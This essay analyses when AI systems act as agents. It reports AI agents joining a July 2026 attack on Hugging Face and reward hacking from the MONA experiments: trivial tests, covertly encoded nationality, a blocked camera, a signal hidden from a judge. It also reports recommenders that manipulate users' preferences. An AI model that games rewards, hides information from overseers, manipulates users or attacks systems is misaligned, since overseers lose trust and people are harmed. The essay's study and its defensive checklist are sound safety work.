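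Better prediction is the most important of these signs, because it applies Dennett's test directly. Recovery is also strong evidence if the remaining members have to do something new. Shared information is the weakest sign, though members can hardly adjust to one another without exchanging some information, directly or indirectly.

The position paper *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, from IBM Research, argues that interaction can give a system more agency than any of its members has. To have agency under the paper's definition, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A language model may be weak on the last two. But a system that combines the model with tools, a memory and other models to check its work could test its actions and correct its mistakes.

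In the paper's simplest example, a person gives a task to one agent, which splits it up and sets a goal for a second agent. Each agent alone decides only how to pursue the goal it is given, but the pair also sets one of its own goals. This example is not very convincing, because a single agent that breaks its task into steps does much the same. The paper argues more convincingly that in longer chains, the more subgoals there are between the person's request and the final action, the less the request constrains that action. A person might ask for more subscribers, the first agent might ask the second for more visitors, and the second might ask a third for more clicks. The third could then choose misleading headlines that drive subscribers away.

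But this chain is also harder to describe as one agent, since its final actions work against the original goal. More freedom to set subgoals doesn't necessarily make a group more unified. The paper says that emergent abilities don't appear automatically and depend on how people design the system.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of language models on a game that requires members to behave differently from one another. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

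If the target is 137 and all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high. Agents that follow the same strategy can alternate between these guesses forever. They could win if three guessed 13 and seven guessed 14, but nobody assigns these roles.

Riedl ran 200 games with GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

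To look for coordination, he measured synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. One of his tests uses the score

S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k; V_next).

V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's current guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The sum runs over all the agents. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do when the amounts from each guess are added up.

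To illustrate the score, suppose two lamps each show red or blue at random every hour, but a hidden switch makes them either always match or always differ, with both settings equally likely. Let V be whether they match. If we see both lamps now, we know whether they will match next hour, which is 1 bit of information. Seeing only one gives us no information about V, so the score is 1. Now suppose both lamps permanently show the same randomly chosen colour, and V is that colour. Either lamp alone gives the same 1 bit as both together, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1, although the lamps agree perfectly. Synergy is therefore different from agreement, and neither requires a goal.

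On this test, only about 3.5% of Riedl's groups had a significant result individually, fewer than the 5% that we would expect by luck from a well-calibrated test. Combining all the groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, so the evidence depends on small effects across many games. Two other measurements gave clearer differences between the conditions:

| | Plain | Personas | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
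| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Evidence that trios of agents jointly predicted the group's next error | None (p = 0.97) | None (p = 0.85) | Strong (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The theory-of-mind groups had the most predictable collective behaviour but the lowest share with significant pairwise synergy. According to Riedl, their behaviour was predictable because the agents aligned themselves with the group's feedback, so a trio revealed no more about the next error than its best pair did. The synergy results also depend on the method. In a stricter version, which sorted guesses into three bins instead of two and compared the agents with a simple search program, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy.

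Better coordination did not clearly lead to more wins. GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but the combination did, with a p-value of 0.014. Riedl also ran 100 games per condition with each of four other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of its plain games, 75% with personas and 71% with theory of mind. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11%, 14% and 5.5%. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes failed to account for changes in the other agents' guesses, and got stuck because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, with no whole number between them.

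These experiments are good evidence that instructions can change how a group coordinates. They are weaker evidence that the group is itself a new agent, because Riedl gave every member the group's goal and told those in the third condition to complement one another. He also warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought and occurs in much simpler systems.

A natural next experiment is to remove an agent mid-game. If one of the seven agents guessing 14 disappeared, the total would fall from 137 to 123, and the others would have to raise their guesses by a combined 14 without knowing why. A group that managed this would pass the recovery test.

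A group that failed to recover could still be highly integrated, though. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that redundancy makes a system robust because other parts hold the same information, but losing one part can destroy synergy. The paper cites experiments inside language models in which disabling the most synergistic components harmed complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. Failure to recover is therefore only weak evidence against a common goal, even though recovery is good evidence for one. Any such result also depends on which parts, outcome and timescale the researcher chooses, according to the paper, much as a verdict on agency depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

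### The agents in the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI agents was involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that 700 joined the attack.

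These figures show large-scale communication, but not whether there was one agent or many. About 500 of the agents that communicated did not join, which suggests that no single plan directed all 1,200. But those 500 could have been doing other work for the same purpose, just as most employees of a company have no part in any given project. The 700 that joined weren't necessarily one agent either, since agents with similar training and tasks could each have decided to join for their own reasons.

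Given only the numbers, the safer description is many agents, 700 of which took part in the same attack. They may have formed one or more collective agents. The best evidence for that would be that when some agents stopped, others changed their own work to fill the gaps, in ways that a common goal predicted better than their individual tasks did.

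## Which agent-type risks narrow methods carry

The attack on Hugging Face was just as harmful whether the 700 agents that joined it formed one agent or many. Similarly, a news site that wants to know whether its bandit could deceive readers or resist being switched off doesn't first have to settle whether the bandit is an agent. It can look for four conditions that make agent-type failures more likely:

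- a long horizon, so that later gains can outweigh the immediate cost of acquiring a resource or misleading someone
- a wide range of actions, including some that could gain resources, deceive people or interfere with oversight
- a model of the world that includes people and overseers, so that the system can predict what they will notice and do
- continued learning in use, so that the system can find strategies that nobody saw during testing.

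All four conditions are matters of degree, and some are more essential than others. If none of a system's actions can affect its off switch, directly or through people, it can't resist shutdown even if it meets the other three conditions. Continued learning is less essential, because a frozen policy can carry out a harmful strategy it learned in training. Trial and error can also partly replace a model of people, much as it replaced planning for the Monte Carlo learner that acquired a resource.

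| System | Horizon | Actions | Model of people and overseers | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 choosing headlines | The next click, plus the value of information | Shows one of a few headlines | None | Yes |
| Contextual bandit | The same | The same | Predicts clicks from readers' features, but nothing about overseers | Yes |
| Recommender trained for long-term engagement | A session or longer | Chooses a sequence of items for each user | Learns how users respond over time | Often, through retraining |
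| Language model agent with tools | A whole task or longer | Can run code and send messages | Has learned from a great deal of text about both | Through its notes, or through retraining |

UCB1 clearly meets only the last condition. It credits a headline only with the clicks that headline receives, so it wouldn't favour one that delayed a shutdown, even if the delay brought in more clicks later. Nothing in UCB1 would lead it to acquire extra servers either, since no arm buys them and the formula doesn't use them. We therefore shouldn't expect it to seek resources or resist shutdown. Improving the algorithm wouldn't change this, because a better bandit only finds the best headline sooner.

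This reasoning assumes that one round's choice doesn't affect the next round's payoff and that no other process selects between versions of the program, but either assumption can be false.

### A payoff that carries over

Suppose a site chooses between two kinds of headline each round, and the reward is average clicks per visit. Arm A yields 0.6 now. Arm B, a cliffhanger, yields 0.4 now and adds 0.5 to the next round's reward, whichever arm the site then chooses, because readers come back curious.

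| Strategy | Payoffs once it is under way | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 every round | 0.6 |
| Alternate | 0.4 for B, then 1.1 for A | 0.75 |
| Always B | 0.9 every round | 0.9 |

A myopic chooser that knows the immediate payoffs always takes A, because A's payoff in the current round is 0.2 higher than B's whatever happened in the last round. If the chooser also gives the next round a weight of g, choosing B loses 0.2 now and gains 0.5 × g from the next round, so it prefers B when g is above 0.4.

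Suppose the site runs twenty versions of its program with slightly different settings. Each month it replaces the versions that have the lowest average payoffs with copies of the best ones, and varies the settings again. A version that shows B in a share b of its rounds has a long-run average of 0.6 + 0.3 × b. If one version's settings happen to make it show B 10% of the time, it averages 0.63, which is higher than the 0.6 of versions that never show B. Some of its copies will show B more often, and they will have the highest averages in the next comparison. After enough months, the site could be running programs that nearly always choose B, although none of them gives any weight to the next round.

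This outer selection loop has a longer horizon than the programs it selects. It needs variation, since it would have nothing to select between if every version always showed A. It also doesn't distinguish good reasons for the later payoff from bad ones. The averages would be the same whether readers returned because they enjoy a serial or because a headline frightened them into checking for updates.

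### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its results. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it, even with plenty of training.

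One of their tests has the same structure as the choice between A and B. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so it averages 0 if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Its policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. The learning rule gives no weight to later rewards, so the learner should learn to defect.

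Without an outer loop, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. More frequent replacement increased the effect, as did larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. A second test, in which a learner could make its later predictions easier by making a worse one now, gave similar results.

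One myopic learner, which used Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive moves. Suppose a program shows headlines A and B equally often but in long spells, so that 90% of its choices repeat the previous one. It would record an average of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65 for A and 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85 for B. B would look better because it usually follows another showing of B, so the program would credit it with the bonus from the round before. If the program chose at random in every round, it would record 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. So a learner whose code looks myopic can still come to favour the arm with the delayed payoff.

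As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward now for more later, another learner gets the benefit. Suppose ten headline programs rotate between ten similar sites, and only one of them chooses B. That program earns 0.4 per round, the program that follows it earns 1.1, and the other eight earn 0.6, so selection now works against B. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exceptions involved small populations and frequent replacement. With ten learners and replacement after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

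Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The outer loop of population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and caused less change below that level. A test on a weak recommender could therefore miss a problem that appears when the recommender improves.

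Krueger and colleagues built the effects on users into the simulation, so we can't learn from the experiment how strongly real readers respond. But it is good evidence that changing the process around a learner can change the learner's behaviour, even if its reward and its own horizon stay the same. Engineers at a news site who automatically keep the winner of each A/B test are running a similar loop.

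### Recommenders that change users' preferences

A recommender can increase clicks by finding what users like or by changing what they like. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a Q-learning program that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance for anything else. Drawing on research into political polarisation, they assumed that seeing content from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on content from their own.

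The program learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out content to identify the user's politics. It then mostly recommended content from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it switched to content from the user's own side, which got more clicks. It did not try to polarise centrists, who would not have responded. It used the same strategy on users whose starting preferences were not in the training data.

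Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this program with a simple, bandit-like rule that recommends at random for ten rounds and then keeps choosing the source with the best record. The rule earned similar rewards without systematically polarising anyone, although some of its random recommendations would have had that effect. In this simulation, the longer horizon led to a manipulative strategy but added very little reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they greatly simplified polarisation and that the experiment is weaker evidence of how real platforms behave.

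Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also simulated users whose preferences changed as they used a recommender. They scored each chosen item in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's original preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. An item that scores well only on the first measure suits preferences that the recommender helped to create. They also trained recommenders with a penalty for losing value on the second and third measures.

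| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up with content that their original selves would not have valued. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, though much less. The penalty worked well, but Carroll and colleagues seem too generous in calling the resulting loss of engagement slight, since the long-horizon recommender lost about 30%.

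A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues suggest training a model of users on records of their past choices and using it to predict the effects of a new recommender before deployment. In their simulation, the model ranked the recommenders correctly but could be badly wrong about how much they differed. It gave one unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. They set up the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change preferences, which might not happen in every real setting.

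Real users may also resist a recommender's influence. The model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) includes people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from changing too much. Simulated users who don't do this may be easier to manipulate than real ones.

The field evidence is mixed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions. Switching the other way had little effect, according to Nature Asia's summary. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was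 turned off.

Experiments on other platforms found smaller effects. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that showing Facebook and Instagram users less content from like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarised. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues manipulated YouTube recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and found only limited effects on polarisation. These results don't rule out slower changes or larger effects on particular groups.

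Even the X result doesn't show that the algorithm promoted content in order to change anyone's politics. To show that, researchers would have to find out whether the same learning process would have recommended different content if recommendations had no effect on people's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans include this comparison in their definition of tampering. It is simple to run in a simulator, but nobody can switch off a real feed's influence on its users. A platform could instead compare long-horizon and myopic versions of its recommender, which would provide weaker but useful evidence.

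### Harms that need no agency

A recommender can also work against what its operators intend simply by learning from new data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to sleep. In a randomised experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

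Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign forced it to explore, users responded, and it then showed them more similar content. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain because it depends on changes in what people saw and how they responded, though Luo and colleagues think these changes fit algorithmic learning better than novelty. If the explanation is right, a contextual bandit could have caused the same harm without planning ahead or representing sleep.

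A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs affect the data it learns from. Ranking by popularity can create one, because posts near the top get more clicks, and the clicks keep them there. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model of such rankings with controlled experiments and reports that personalisation and rewards for engagement together increase polarisation.

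A system can also optimise a poor proxy, a measure that only partly matches what its operators want. If a misleading headline gets 8% of readers to click and an accurate one gets 5%, a bandit that maximises clicks will favour the misleading one. This doesn't require the bandit to plan or the readers to change. In a case of misuse, the system does what its operators want, as when a fraudster uses the same algorithm to find the most effective wording for a scam email.

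Such harms can be serious, so a system isn't safe just because it isn't an agent. They also call for different remedies. The news site can replace clicks with a better measure, and an email provider can block the fraudster's account. Neither has to worry that the bandit will hide its behaviour, as they might with a more capable system pursuing its own goal.

### Whether economic pressure turns tools into agents

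An operator may need to assess a narrow system more than once, because it may not stay narrow. Gwern argues that competition will push developers to replace tools with agents, partly because people are slow. Amdahl's law describes how much a whole process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a person's checks take half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. Suppose a program takes one minute to choose a headline and an editor takes nine to approve it. Making the program twice as fast cuts the total from ten minutes to nine and a half, while letting it publish without approval cuts the total to one minute.

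People may also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, the humans originally chose most of the moves. As programs improved, the humans increasingly chose between the programs' suggestions, and eventually they lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain because customers want results more than advice.

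Drexler argues instead that bounded services can provide the same benefits, because a service can act quickly and without approval even when its task is limited. On this view, the editor's nine minutes are a reason to let the program publish headlines by itself, but not to let it decide what the site should achieve over the next ten years, since people rarely have to make that decision and can take their time over it.

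The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Gwern's point about speed supports removing human approval from frequent decisions, which widens a system's range of actions, but it gives much less support for open-ended goals. The arguments conflict more when long-term results are worth money and hard for people to plan for. For example, a company that wants subscribers to stay for years has a reason to optimise directly for long-term retention.

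Recommender systems have moved partway toward what Gwern describes. He cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to a reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues describe optimisation for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its platform. These changes lengthen the systems' horizon, but the systems still choose from a limited set of items.

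Language models have changed more. By 2026, developers had turned systems that answer questions into agents that search the web and edit code, and in the July attack, groups of these agents broke into another company's systems. This supports Gwern's prediction that useful tools would acquire the ability to act. Drexler's account still fits many uses, such as fixing one bug or writing one report, where the user sets the task and the work has a natural end. But the attack is evidence that giving an agent a limited task doesn't by itself limit its actions, so operators also have to restrict what it can do.

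### What a shorter horizon costs

Developers could resist some of this pressure by limiting the horizon in training. The main recent proposal is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested at Google DeepMind. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, when the hack takes more than one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards after an action:

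r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and γ is the weight given to the future. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r₁ + approval.

An editor who thinks readers will return because they enjoy cliffhangers might give headline B an approval of 0.5. B then scores 0.9 to A's 0.6, and the program learns to choose B. If she thinks B misleads people, or can't see why it would help, she gives it 0 and the program chooses A. The foresight comes from the editor, so she doesn't have to detect a harmful strategy after the program has learned it. If she wrongly rejects a harmless strategy, the site loses 0.3 clicks per visit, a third of what it could have had.

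Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let it use nationality without mentioning it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
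- In a small grid world, a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. The episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. With a longer horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed one box in, as intended.

These tests are fairly simple. The first two have only two steps and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement through training. The results still show that a shorter horizon can improve real performance when the measured reward is faulty.

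The method doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A system may also have an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives approval, although it gains nothing from setting up rewards in later steps. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and a very capable system might do serious damage even in a small step.

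The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the rewritten application. The system being trained learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the text, and the reward hack returned. An outer loop could cause a similar problem. If a company trained twenty systems with MONA and kept the most profitable one each year, it would again be selecting for long-term results, even if no one understood how the winner achieved them.

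The main drawback is that a system won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. One of AlphaGo's moves in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol baffled expert players, who later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move. For current systems, they think better monitoring is enough and don't recommend MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. That advice dates from January 2025, and the July 2026 attack makes the exception more relevant to agents with access to other people's computers. For a headline bandit, a short horizon is already the default and usually has little downside.

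### A checklist for narrow systems

The operators of a narrow system can use the following checks before deployment and repeat them after any change in the last column.

| What to check | How to measure it | Changes that call for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Offer an option that pays less now and more later. Compare results when each option runs for an hour at a time with results when the choice is random in every round | Rewarding return visits, subscriptions or long-term engagement |
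| Range of actions | List everything the system can change without human approval, including through other software | Letting a tool carry out its own advice, or giving it access to messages, money or code |
| Model of people and overseers | Vary whether anyone is monitoring the system and see whether its choices change | Adding detailed user histories, or replacing a simple predictor with a language model |
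| Learning in use | Change the payoffs and time the response | Turning on live updates, or retraining more often |
| Outer selection loop | Record which results decide whether a version survives, and over what period | Automatically adopting the winners of A/B tests, or tuning settings automatically |
| Effects on users | Compare users with a group that gets random or chronological recommendations, and continue after the trial ends | More personalisation, a new audience, or a large gain in accuracy |
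| Cost of a horizon limit | Compare limited and unlimited versions on the training reward and on an independent measure of quality | Lengthening the horizon, or basing approval on observed results |

For the two headlines, the first check would clearly show the carry-over. B would do better in hour-long runs, and A would do better when the headline was chosen at random each round. If payoffs didn't carry over, both methods would give roughly the same answer.

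Researchers need more than one measure of a feed's effects on users, since a feed could make people angrier without changing how they vote. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, specified ten main outcomes in advance, including polarisation, empathy between groups, mental health, political knowledge and engagement.

An operator also has to decide how much change is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step, relative to what would have happened under a baseline system. For example, a news site might let readers' interest in political stories differ from the comparison group's by up to 10 percentage points over a year and 2 in any month. The site should set these limits before the trial, because once engagement has risen, the people who benefit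 from it will have a reason to call almost any shift acceptable.
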